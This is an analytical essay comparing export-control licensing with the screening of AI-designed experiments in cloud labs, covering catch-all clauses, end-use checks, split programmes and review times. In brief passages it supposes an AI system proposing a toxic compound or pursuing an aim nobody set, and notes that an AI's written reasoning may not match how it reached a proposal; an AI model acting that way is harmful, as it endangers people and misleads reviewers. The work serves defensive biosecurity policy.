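# Where export-control precedents fail as models for screening AI-proposed experiments

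## How export licensing works, and what screening AI-proposed experiments would involve

Export controls are national laws that require a company or person to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to a foreign country or buyer. Many of the controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A fermenter, a closed vessel for growing microorganisms, is about as useful to a biological weapons programme as to a vaccine maker. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, trace the American peacetime system to a Cold War statute of 1949. They write that under President George H. W. Bush, part of the effort shifted to weapons of mass destruction, and this shift brought rules that depend on who will use an item and for what.

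AI-proposed experiments are much newer than export licensing. An AI system designs the experiment, and people or machines carry it out. Most of this work, typically on catalysts, new materials and proteins, gives no reason for suspicion. The security worry is that a line of research could lead towards a chemical or biological weapon through steps that each look ordinary, so someone who reviews the steps individually may approve every one.

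Export officials have dealt for decades with a problem that looks similar to screening experiments. A laboratory incubator is harmless, so they want to know whose laboratory it is going to. They use a rule that lets the state stop almost any item bound for a weapons programme, and this rule looks like a ready-made model for reviewing experiments. Very little has been written on whether it is a good one. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) comes nearest. It covers how existing export law applies to laboratories that customers operate remotely, but does not address whether experiment review should imitate that law. Most of the comparison is therefore inferred from the export rules and the writing on automated laboratories.

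### One export, from order to penalty

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for twenty laboratory incubators from a trading company abroad, which claims to be buying for a university. The office in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce. (The European Union's dual-use regulation follows the same plan, a list plus a rule for unlisted items.)

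The manufacturer starts with the control list, which is published and names the items that need a licence because of what they are. Each entry on the American list has a classification number and a reason for control, and the reason and the destination usually determine whether the export needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, for instance, listed equipment for producing biological agents needs a licence for every destination outside a group of about forty cooperating countries, while a few toxins need one even for Canada or the United Kingdom. A listed fermenter would need a licence on this ground alone. The incubators, however, may not be on the list.

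An unlisted item can still need a licence under a catch-all clause, which applies when the exporter knows or suspects that the item will go to a weapons programme, or when the government has told the exporter so. The American version for chemical and biological weapons, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, has two triggers. The first is the exporter's knowledge that the item will be used in the design, development, production or stockpiling of such weapons anywhere in the world ("know", in these regulations, covers more than certainty). The second is a notice from the Bureau that a particular sale, or the sale of specified items to a particular customer, carries an unacceptable risk of such use. A senior official must authorise the notice, and the Bureau must follow an oral notice with a written one within two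 working days. An exporter who has received no notice still needs a licence if it knows the item will be used this way.

Almost anything can fall under the clause because, as Fergusson and colleagues point out, nearly every item of US origin is subject to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) has similar clauses for nuclear explosives and for missiles, and the nuclear clause also covers items that serve the forbidden activity only indirectly. In the example, the manufacturer finds that the university has no biology department and that the delivery address belongs to an institute with links to a biological weapons programme, so it applies for a licence.

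The next stage is end-use analysis, in which officials assess who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, they examine the item and its end use, the reliability of each party to the sale, and any available intelligence. They can order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether the statements in the application are true. If the foreign government prevents the check, officials consider that in their decision.

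For listed chemical and biological items, Bureau of Industry and Security rules give officials more factors to consider. These include whether any party has been refused a licence or has bought items clandestinely, whether the end user can store the item securely, and how good the export controls are in the importing country and the countries along the route. For nuclear-related goods, officials also check whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the user. The order for twenty incubators would pass the first of these checks, since a microbiology course could use them, but it would do poorly on the second because the university has no biologists.

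The departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application. Chemical and biological cases can go to an interagency group called the Shield, which also reviews unlisted items if the destination or customer causes concern. When the departments disagree, the case goes through up to three increasingly senior committees and can reach the President.

Officials have to decide whether selling the incubators would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. If they judge that it would, the Bureau of Industry and Security notifies the applicant that it intends to refuse the licence before doing so. The notice gives the legal basis, as many of the Bureau's reasons as national security allows, and any changes that might make the application acceptable. The applicant has twenty days to reply and can later appeal. A licence covers only the item, uses and parties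 in the application, subject to any conditions the Bureau adds, and the exporter has to tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue.

Officials may also inspect after delivery. Shipping without a required licence is an offence. Fergusson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the maximum criminal penalty for each violation was a $1 million fine, twenty years in prison, or both. The civil penalty was up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a violator could lose the right to export at all.

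### The four supplier regimes

Refusing a licence in one country achieves little if a manufacturer in another fills the order, so exporting states coordinate through four informal groups called supplier regimes. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, covers chemical and biological items. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and the equipment and technology for building them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from 1975, sets guidelines for exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, approved in 1996 as successor to the Western allies' Cold War export committee, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

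None of the four is legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes a body without a charter, whose members treat its lists as a baseline and decide the rest themselves. The group admits new members only by consensus, and outsiders have long complained about its terms of admission. Its 2002 guidelines have two main provisions. Members must be able to stop any export, listed or not, that an importer might use in a chemical or biological weapons programme. They also pledge to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, which depends on members telling one another about refusals through messages called denial notifications. Only national law gives these controls legal force, so a company that ships a listed toxin without a licence breaks only its own country's law.

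### An experiment, from proposal to cloud lab

Screening an experiment means reviewing the proposal for hazards, misuse and side effects before anyone runs it. A hazard such as an overheating reaction is the same whoever orders the experiment, so a competent reviewer can find it in the protocol. Misuse is harder to detect because it depends on what the customer wants the result for.

Much of the discussion concerns cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that run experiments customers order remotely through software. Brockmann and colleagues note that writers disagree on usage, and that some reserve the term "self-driving laboratory" for one in which AI also chooses the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which such a laboratory represents current knowledge, selects an experiment, translates it into an executable protocol, runs it,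 analyses the data and begins again. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) points out that a laboratory may use an AI agent without preparing its samples autonomously or running the whole cycle by itself.

Take a detergent maker that wants a starch-digesting enzyme to survive hot washes. It asks an AI system to find the mixture of salts and stabilisers in which the enzyme lasts longest, and it rents time in a cloud lab. A reviewer could step in at any of these stages:

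1. Setting the goal. People at the company fix the aim, the permitted materials and the budget. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* works in roughly this way: it selects and interprets measurements within approved campaign limits, and the laboratory's own services keep authority over the instruments. A reviewer here sees the purpose of the whole campaign, or at least the purpose that the company states, but none of the individual experiments exist yet.
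2. Proposing the experiments. The AI system proposes ninety-six mixtures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends an AI guardrail at this point, so that dangerous or unethical experiments never enter the pool of candidates. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a screening layer for biological designs by AI agents, which issues a "passport" to a plan that passes. The tool does not cover the step that turns a request into a structured plan, or anything that a laboratory does after the passport. A reviewer who relies on it would still need some way of knowing that the approved plan and the executed one are the same.
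3. Placing the order. The company opens an account with a name, an affiliation and payment details, encodes the protocol in the provider's software, and posts a sample of the enzyme. The provider now sees customer, materials and instructions together. Some providers already screen the types of experiment that customers order, according to Brockmann and colleagues. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and proposes that an independent AI overseer examine any sequence that an agent submits to a cloud lab for synthesis, while conceding that centralised screening of this kind is insufficient alone.
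4. Simulating the run. Software can first execute the protocol on a digital model of the laboratory. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, which rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously and robot movements that would end in a collision. The reason for having one is that AI systems can write protocols with perfect syntax that are physically dangerous, a problem on which *Safe-SDL* (2026) concentrates. For the enzyme, the simulation mostly confirms that the liquids fit their containers.
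5. Running and adjusting. The robots mix, heat and measure. Data reach the customer in close to real time, and the AI system drops the weaker mixtures and proposes another ninety-six. A reviewer could compare each new batch with the original goal and ask whether the campaign has drifted.
6. Returning the results. The laboratory sends back the data and sometimes a physical product. This is the last chance to withhold anything. The provider also keeps a record of every action, which would help an investigator but comes too late to prevent anything.

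The simulation is the most mechanical of these checks, and it can be run without knowing why the customer wants the experiment. But because it ignores purpose, a protocol can pass every physical test and still be one step in a weapons project.

### Why reviewing one experiment at a time fails

A split programme is a hazardous line of research divided into experiments that each look harmless alone. Suppose a thousand research projects a year use the same routine measurement, and one of them is a weapons project. A reviewer who sees only the measurement can either approve it, which lets the weapons project go ahead, or refuse it, which also stops 999 legitimate projects. Knowing more chemistry does not help, because the measurement is the same in every project. To tell the weapons project from the others, the reviewer needs to know about the project's other experiments or its purpose.

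A research programme can also be split up without any intent to deceive, because a self-driving laboratory routinely divides research into small steps.

A similar pattern exists in the synthetic DNA trade. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that individually unregulated pieces can together correspond to a controlled agent. Its remedies include linking related orders and requiring authorisation for experiments. Linking orders supplies the missing information about the rest of the project, but only if somebody can see all the orders, and a single provider sees only its own.

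Brockmann and colleagues expect a cloud lab to be useful to a weapons programme only at the development and testing stages, and they consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce agents there on a military scale without detection. Scaling up, weaponisation and the need for tacit knowledge from laboratory experience remain serious hurdles. Screening a split programme would therefore cover only some of the steps towards a weapon. Those steps are still worth screening, but a failure there would not give anyone a finished weapon.

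The catch-all clause is attractive because officials who apply it consider the other kind of missing information, the purpose. They can reach opposite decisions on two identical incubators depending on which programme will use each one, even if neither incubator looks suspicious. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rules for listed chemical and biological items, an export intended for a weapons programme counts as a material contribution to it, however small the export is. A similar rule for experiments would rule out the defence that each step was too small to matter. It would allow the detergent maker's stability test but block the same test if it belonged to a weapons project.

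### The analogy as an argument

Nobody in the works above sets the analogy out formally, but a reasonable reconstruction runs as follows:

- Export control can judge whether a harmless-looking item belongs to a weapons programme, because certain conditions hold.
- Experiment screening needs to judge whether a harmless-looking experiment belongs to a hazardous line of research.
- Therefore experiment screening can do so by copying export control.

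Export officials' ability to do something under certain conditions does not show that experiment reviewers can do something similar, even if they need to. The conclusion follows only if the same conditions hold for experiments or something else can take their place. Licensing seems to depend on at least five such conditions.

- Knowledge of the end use. Somebody has to find out what the item is for. Licensing officials have the application, the parties' past record, checks on the recipient and the work of intelligence agencies. If neither the exporter nor the government suspects anything, the catch-all clause never comes into play, and Brockmann and colleagues call its effective use "inherently dependent" on such information.
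- Time. The incubators can sit in a warehouse while departments consult one another, for weeks if need be.
- A stoppable object. Refusing the licence keeps the incubators out of the buyer's hands, and customs officers at the port can enforce the refusal.
- Jurisdiction. An export takes place, and some state has legal power over the exporter.
- Accepted authority. Exporters, and enough other governments, treat the decision as one that the state is entitled to make. A manufacturer who disagrees files an appeal.

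The conditions are partly independent. A reviewer might know what an experiment is for but have no legal power to stop it, or have that power but learn the purpose only after the data was sent out. The analogy can therefore hold for some conditions and fail for others, so it makes sense to test each one separately.

A test has three possible results. The first is that the condition is absent in the new setting. For example, if the detergent maker and the cloud lab are in the same country, there is ordinarily no export for the law to control. Screening then needs a different legal basis, which refining the licensing procedure cannot provide.

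The condition may also hold only in part. A cloud lab learns something about its customers, but Brockmann and colleagues find it unclear how far a provider could verify a stated affiliation with a university. Here the precedent may still apply with adjustments, and the argument depends on how much verification is possible, what it costs, and how many errors it produces.

The last possibility is that the condition is already weak in export control itself. Brockmann and colleagues call controls on intangible transfers, in which technology crosses a border as data or advice rather than as a physical object, "notoriously difficult to implement", and this was true before language models were connected to laboratory robots. Because both settings share such a weakness, it doesn't distinguish them, but it does count against the claim that export control can do the job in the first place. That claim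 is less secure than advocates of the precedent might assume. The Arms Control Association reports the Australia Group members' belief that their regime impedes the spread of chemical and biological weapons, but adds that its effectiveness is hard to gauge definitively.

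## How a reviewer learns what the work is for

Neither an exporter nor a licensing officer can tell from an incubator what the buyer will grow in it. Catch-all clauses therefore depend on what somebody already knows or has good reason to believe about its intended use. Their wording matters for experiment screening because it determines how much a reviewer must find out before acting, and who must find it out.

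### What counts as knowing

In the American clauses, "know" has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019), people know of a circumstance if they are sure of it or are aware of a high probability that it exists or will come about. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the same term. The nuclear clause used to read "know or have reason to know", and the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a note that the shorter wording does not reduce anybody's responsibilities.

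Suppose the incubator manufacturer's sales manager learns that the delivery address belongs to an institute with links to a weapons programme, and ships anyway, hoping it is a coincidence. She probably meets the standard for knowledge, both in this case and if she tells her staff never to look up addresses. But if the address is an ordinary warehouse and nothing else about the order looks odd, she does not know, and she needs no licence under this part of the clause even if the warehouse supplies a weapons programme.

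The government's notice is meant for that last situation, since it depends on officials' view of the risk, not the exporter's beliefs. The Bureau can also amend the regulations so that a notice applies to everyone. If the goods are already in transit when the notice arrives, the exporter has to stop and get a licence before continuing.

Under the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item once the national authority has told it that the item is, or may be, intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles that could deliver them. An exporter who is aware of such a use without having been told must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. In the United States, by contrast, the exporter's knowledge alone is enough to require a licence.

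Member states may also add a lower threshold, under which an exporter needs authorisation if it has "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), sixteen states had done so by May 2026, although in Belgium the rule covers only the Flemish and Walloon regions. The eleven that had not include Germany, France and the Netherlands. An Austrian company therefore needs authorisation to export to a customer it suspects of a weapons use, but under this provision a German company with the same suspicion about the same customer does not.

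In a few areas, an American exporter's ignorance does not remove the licence requirement. The missile clause applies to an exporter who knows that an item will go into rockets or drones in certain listed countries but cannot determine their range, or whether they will carry weapons of mass destruction. For some chip-making items, Americans need a licence even if they do not know whether the foreign plant makes advanced chips, and for the most sensitive equipment they need one whatever the end use. The Bureau seems to have decided that knowledge was too weak a test in these cases and relied instead on the country and the type of equipment. An experiment screen could likewise treat an unclear purpose as a reason for further review. It would have to do so only for a narrow class of experiments, since the purpose of early research is often unclear for innocent reasons.

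### Where the information comes from

To apply these tests, an exporter or official needs information from outside the sale, because examining the item is not enough. Most of the export-control system exists to supply that information.

Officials have to compare even the end-use statement, which is part of the sale, with something else, because it rests on the buyer's word. The European Union regulation normally requires one with an application for an individual authorisation. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) commit members to considering how credible the buyer's assurances are, what part distributors and brokers play, and whether those intermediaries can produce an authenticated certificate naming the final user.

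Exporters do some of this comparison themselves. The American regulations come with "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists red flags such as a product that does not fit the buyer's business (the example given is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers) or a customer who declines routine installation and training. Without a red flag, an exporter generally has no duty to verify what the customer tells it. Spotting a red flag takes experience with normal customers, and a cloud lab whose customers are all doing something new has much less of it than a firm that has sold fermenters for thirty years.

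Governments also publish the names of parties they distrust. The American Entity List names organisations that officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy interests, and each entry specifies which exports to them need a licence. The Unverified List names parties whose good faith officials could not confirm, often because they could not complete a check on an earlier shipment. An exporter who looks up a customer on these lists benefits from an investigation without seeing the evidence behind it. Post-shipment checks add to the record. If inspectors find that the incubators have left the university, they cannot stop that sale, but they can use the finding when the buyer orders again.

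Reviewers can also learn from earlier refusals. An EU authority that refuses a licence must notify the other member states and the Commission, and the refusal stays on record until the authority revokes it, with a review every three years. Before deciding on an application, a member state must check for refusals of an "essentially identical" transaction, meaning one with essentially the same item and the same end user or consignee. If it finds one, it must consult the state that refused. It may still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other member states. These duties also apply to unlisted items.

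Under the Australia Group's no-undercut policy, members pledge to consult one another about refused sales. The policy does not apply to refusals under national catch-all clauses, which the Group only encourages members to tell one another about. The commitment is therefore weakest for unlisted, ordinary-looking items, which are the closest counterpart to ordinary-looking experiments. Matching by item and buyer helps when a buyer repeats a refused order in another country, but it reveals little about a programme whose purchases all differ.

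Countries share broader patterns at meetings. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes an Information Exchange, where members share risk assessments and trends in illicit procurement, and an Enforcement Exchange, where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers discuss cases. A licensing officer who has never seen a particular kind of front company can learn about it from officials in a country that has.

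### Rabta and Iraq

Two procurement efforts of the 1980s show how little officials could learn from the transactions alone, and so how much depends on this outside information. Both predate most of the present rules, so they are poor evidence of how well officials would do today.

Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and described it as a pharmaceutical factory. Its main supplier was the West German chemical company Imhausen-Chemie. Part of the paperwork listed the destination as a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong, and a state-owned German engineering firm that drew up plans said it had believed this. Much of the equipment was of a kind that any chemical works might buy.

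American intelligence connected the companies to the site in Libya, reportedly through satellite photographs and intercepted calls, and the United States shared its suspicions with the German government in 1988. When the American press named Imhausen in early 1989, German officials examined the company and at first reported no evidence against it. The government changed its position within weeks, and in 1990 a court sentenced the company's head to five years in prison. The government also had to tell parliament that its own agencies had received indications for years.

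So the outside information existed well before anybody acted on it. Officials who examined the company early on had been told what to look for, but they still failed to find it at first. Brockmann recounts that the exposure of the affair led states to tighten controls considerably on chemical weapons and their precursors.

Iraq bought chemicals and equipment for its chemical weapons programme partly through a state enterprise for pesticide production. Pesticide makers use some of the same materials, and Iraq had a large farming sector, so both the orders and the buyer were plausible. Brockmann notes that a United Nations investigation into the use of chemical weapons against Iran revealed purchases from several Western states. By then Iraq had already used the weapons. No supplier or supplier's government had seen more than its own part of the orders.

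During the 1980s, licensing officers at the US Department of Commerce reviewed and approved shipments of bacterial cultures to Iraqi recipients, including the University of Baghdad. Laboratories everywhere use such cultures for medical and veterinary research, so a university was a believable customer. In 1994 a Senate committee reported that United Nations inspectors had found the same organisms in Iraq's biological weapons programme. The officers had asked about the end use and received a plausible answer. They either lacked the information to contradict it or did not use it.

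### What an experiment reviewer has instead

A reviewer at the cloud lab that tests the detergent maker's enzyme has five kinds of evidence: the protocol, the stated goal, the customer's identity, the AI system's written reasoning and the log of earlier proposals.

The protocol is far more detailed than an export application because robots need every material, quantity and step specified, but the extra detail reveals little about the work's purpose.

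The stated goal has the same weakness as an end-use statement, because the customer writes both. A reviewer can at least check whether the experiment serves the goal. If a company says it wants an enzyme for hot washes but orders measurements unrelated to heat or detergent, the mismatch is a red flag, like a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A cover story that fits the experiments would pass this check, as Iraq's pesticide enterprise did.

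Knowing a customer's identity helps mainly when a reviewer can check it against an outside record. A cloud lab can search published government lists for a customer, which will catch parties that an agency has already investigated, but it will find nothing there about a start-up founded last month. Even a claimed university affiliation may be hard to verify.

Many AI systems explain in writing why they are proposing a step. Export control has no real counterpart to this, though a licensing officer would find a buyer's internal notes on why it wanted twenty incubators useful. But the AI system's explanation may not accurately describe the process that produced the proposal. Even accurate reasoning reflects only the goal the system received. If a customer gives the system a narrow technical problem without the larger purpose, the reasoning will cover the narrow problem.

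The log, discussed further below, is the most promising of the five. But all five come from the customer, the customer's software or the laboratory's own dealings with the customer. None can replace an intelligence report or another country's refusal.

American law already gives a laboratory some reason to care about a customer's purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rules on "support", Americans need a licence to perform any contract or service that they know may assist the design or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Running a customer's experiment seems to count as a service, and "may assist" is an easier test to meet than "will be used". But the rule applies only if the laboratory knows that its work may assist a weapon, and it will rarely learn that from the five kinds of evidence above.

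### When nobody intended the hazard

So far, the customer has always had a purpose for the reviewer to discover, even if the customer was hiding it. An AI system can also propose a dangerous step that no human wanted.

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a compound that kills a crop pest and breaks down quickly in soil. The system proposes forty candidates for a cloud lab to make and test, and one of them would probably be extremely toxic to people. The system looked for compounds that scored well on the measures it was given, which did not include toxicity to humans. Because the company described its goal honestly, end-use analysis would correctly conclude that it wants a pesticide, but that conclusion would not help a reviewer identify the toxic compound.

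A competent chemist will probably spot the danger in a protocol when it comes from a single, recognisably dangerous compound. Reading the protocol works less well when the danger lies in what a series of results reveals together. An AI system might run a series of reasonable experiments whose combined data would be useful to a weapons programme, even though no one had planned the series for that purpose. The series would look like a split programme, but there would be nobody whose intentions a reviewer could investigate.

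Whether AI systems have purposes in the relevant sense is disputed, but screening probably does not have to wait for an answer. A reviewer who treated the AI system itself as the party with a purpose would have a practical problem, because export control's outside information concerns people, organisations and states. An AI system has no record of refused licences and no previous address for an inspector to visit. If a system pursued a harmful aim that nobody had given it, checks on the customer would find nothing wrong because the customer would be innocent.

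The legal standard of knowledge is also hard to apply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations definition, awareness is inferred from facts "known to a person" and from the wilful avoidance of facts. Suppose the pesticide system's reasoning for candidate 31 mentions probable toxicity to humans, among several hundred pages of text that day, and nobody at the company reads it. If managers told staff not to read the reasoning, that looks like wilful avoidance. But if nobody had time, the company arguably did not know, even though the warning was in its own files. Exporters must sometimes have similar problems with unread email, but for a company using an AI system to design experiments, this could be normal. A screening rule would need to settle whether a company is responsible for warnings that its systems wrote but nobody read.

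The risk test is the part of export law best suited to cases where intent is missing. The Bureau can base its notice on an unacceptable risk of diversion, and Australia Group members undertake to refuse a listed item if they find a significant risk that it will be diverted, even if the buyer is honest. A reviewer could similarly ask who might be able to use an experiment's result and for what, a question that has an answer whether or not anybody intended harm.

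However, a test that looks only at what a result could be used for has the same outcome for every project that produces the result, so a reviewer must again approve all of them or refuse all of them. Export officials avoid this by assessing the risk of diversion for a particular buyer, place and route, which again requires information about the parties.

### What complete records can show

Defenders of experiment screening can fairly reply to much of this that a reviewer with complete logs sees more of the work than a licensing officer does. The officer sees one application for one item, perhaps followed by one inspection, while the reviewer sees every experiment in order, the proposals the AI system dropped, and the result that preceded each change of direction.

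If the detergent maker runs two thousand experiments over ten weeks and the test conditions drift away from those in a washing machine, the reviewer can see when the drift began and which result preceded it. The incubator manufacturer never learns anything comparable about what its customer grew. A false story is also harder to sustain across two thousand experiments than in one order, because each choice has to make sense for the stated goal. The method also works to some extent when nobody intends harm, since the reviewer can notice where a campaign is heading without knowing anyone's intent.

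This is probably the best reason to think experiment screening could be better than export control at discovering what work is for. It assumes that someone can interpret the logs and that the logs cover the whole project.

The second assumption will often be false for innocent reasons. Laboratories specialise, so a customer may use one for synthesis and another for measurement, and do the rest itself. Suppose a project looks suspicious only if a reviewer sees two particular experiments together. If each experiment is equally likely to go to any of four laboratories, the chance that one laboratory sees both is one in four. If the reviewer needs to see three, the chance falls to one in sixteen. Each laboratory may have perfect records of its own work and still have no reason for concern, which is roughly the position Iraq's suppliers were in.

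Exporting states responded to that problem by sharing refusals. Laboratories could do the same, but a split programme may produce no refusals to share, because each laboratory approved what it saw. They would have to pool records of approved work, which is a much larger demand. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU member states reported 487 refusals in 2024 against 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Sharing only refusals exposes less than half of one per cent of that total to other governments. Recognising a split programme across laboratories might require sharing most of the remainder, including the work of companies that compete with one another.

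### What outside information is worth

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much a reviewer loses without outside information. A network of laboratories receives a million proposals, of which 100, or 1 in 10,000, belong to a hazardous line of research. A screen that examines only the proposals flags 95% of the hazardous ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a second version, tips and customer records first narrow the pool to 10,000 proposals, including all 100 hazardous ones.

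| | All proposals | Narrowed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Hazardous proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Hazardous proposals flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless proposals flagged | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 0.9% | about 49% |

The screen is equally good in both columns. What changes is the base rate, the share of proposals that were hazardous to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

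odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds by 95. It raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 105, and odds of 1 to 99 to nearly 1 to 1, or about 49%. For the screen to reach 49% on the full million proposals without outside help, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

The example overstates how much outside information helps, because it assumes that narrowing the pool keeps every hazardous proposal in it. If tips and records pointed to only half of them, the other 50 would be outside the pool, where nobody would look for them. Agencies may also fail to act on the information they have, as German agencies did with Rabta, where they had indications for years and did little with them. Harmless proposals in the narrowed pool may also be harder to clear, since they are there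 because they looked odd to someone. If the false-positive rate in that pool were 5%, only about 16% of alarms would be correct.

The example also assumes favourable conditions for the screen, because a sensitivity of 95% with a false-positive rate of 1% is possible only if hazardous proposals look different from harmless ones. When a split programme uses the same routine measurement as everybody else, the screen flags hazardous and harmless uses at the same rate, so an alarm does not change the odds that a proposal is hazardous.

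Export officials also normally start from a narrowed pool. Of the EU's 2024 total, the European Commission attributes 112,794 entries to general authorisations, which cover whole classes of exports in advance, and only 18,549 to individual licences. If most of the 487 refusals came from individual applications, as seems likely, officials refused about 1 in 39 of those applications. A refusal does not prove that a weapons programme was involved, so this is not a base rate as the table uses the term. But it suggests that the type of item, the destination and sometimes a tip have already greatly narrowed the pool that officials review individually.

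A laboratory can narrow the pool somewhat on its own by looking more closely at certain types of experiment. That should help with experiments that are unusual or dangerous in themselves, but the steps of a split programme are, by definition, ordinary types. To narrow the pool for those steps, a laboratory would need information about customers and their other work, and governments and other laboratories hold most of that information.

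## Review speed and the number of cases

Information from governments and other laboratories takes time to arrive. Incubators can wait in a warehouse during an export review, but when an AI system bases each experiment on the previous result, pausing one experiment for review delays all the work that follows. How much this matters depends on how long a review takes, how many cases there are, and what counts as one case.

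### The licensing clock

*§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 90 calendar days from registering an export license application to resolve it or refer it to the President. BIS has nine days for a first review, in which it can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, or send it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department makes no recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

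The rest of the timetable is for disputes. When departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, the lowest of three committees that settle such cases, has 14 days to decide. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal. The two higher committees have 11 days each, and a five-day window for appeal follows each decision. Together the steps come to exactly 90 days:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90

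An undisputed application should therefore be ready for a decision by about day 39. The statute behind these rules (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 50*) includes Congress's non-binding view that licensing should generally take 30 days.

The 90-day limit does not include the days BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions. BIS can also exclude the time it spends checking the recipient, seeking another government's assurance about the end use, or holding a consultation that a supplier regime requires. These last three steps provide the outside information that end-use analysis relies on, so the limit does not cover some of the most useful parts of the review.

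### How long licences take

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* records 37,943 processed applications and an average processing time of 38 days, including the time other departments took. BIS approved 85% of them, returned 13% without action and refused 580, or about 2%. Only 614 applications went to the Operating Committee and 45 of those were escalated beyond it, so disputes between departments can't account for much of the average.

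An exporter that is unsure how the control list classifies its product can ask BIS. This sounds like an easier question, but the answer took much longer, an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023. An experiment screen that used a list would probably get many such questions, because researchers often propose things that the people who wrote the list did not think of.

Licensing had slowed by 2025. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for the applications processed in calendar year 2025. There were about 30,500 of these applications, nearly 20% fewer than in fiscal 2023. The report's average for 2024 was already 60 days, so almost all of the increase since 2023 came before 2025.

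These averages cover only the applications that BIS finished. An application that has been waiting for a year does not affect the average until BIS decides it, so an agency could report a short average by clearing its easy cases and setting the hard ones aside. This may partly explain why exporters describe much longer waits.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026. In the resulting report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. The survey had 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and it reached companies through three trade associations with an interest in the result. Some respondents skipped questions, and the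 review-time percentages are consistent with 27 answers, in which case 56% would be 15 companies.

CSIS acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. It also found a median review time of 210 days among firms that listed China as a main market and 135 days among the other firms, but there were only seven others.

A newer survey has similar limits. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports on 31 companies that responded to a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, in July 2026. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before the present administration.

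Both surveys are reasonable evidence that some technology companies, especially those selling to China, wait far longer than the official average. A smaller gap already existed in fiscal 2022, when applications for China took about 77 days and all applications about 40, according to the South China Morning Post. But neither survey can show how long the typical applicant waits. The official averages are better for calculations about the whole system, although they leave out pending cases.

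### What counts as one experiment

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud lab in Boston, announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had designed a large series of experiments for Ginkgo's robots. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a cost of $422 per gram for a standard test protein, 40% below the best earlier result.

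The trade publication R&D World counted 36,000 experiments, one for each different mixture the laboratory tested. In the software that checked GPT-5's designs, one "experiment" was a plastic plate with 384 small wells, which held 78 mixtures in four copies each, along with controls. By that definition there were about 580 experiments.

The sources disagree about what these totals cover. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates to six rounds of work. Smith and colleagues give them as totals for the whole project and put the six rounds at 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, though their figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the unit, since the same project can be counted as 36,000 mixtures or as six rounds.

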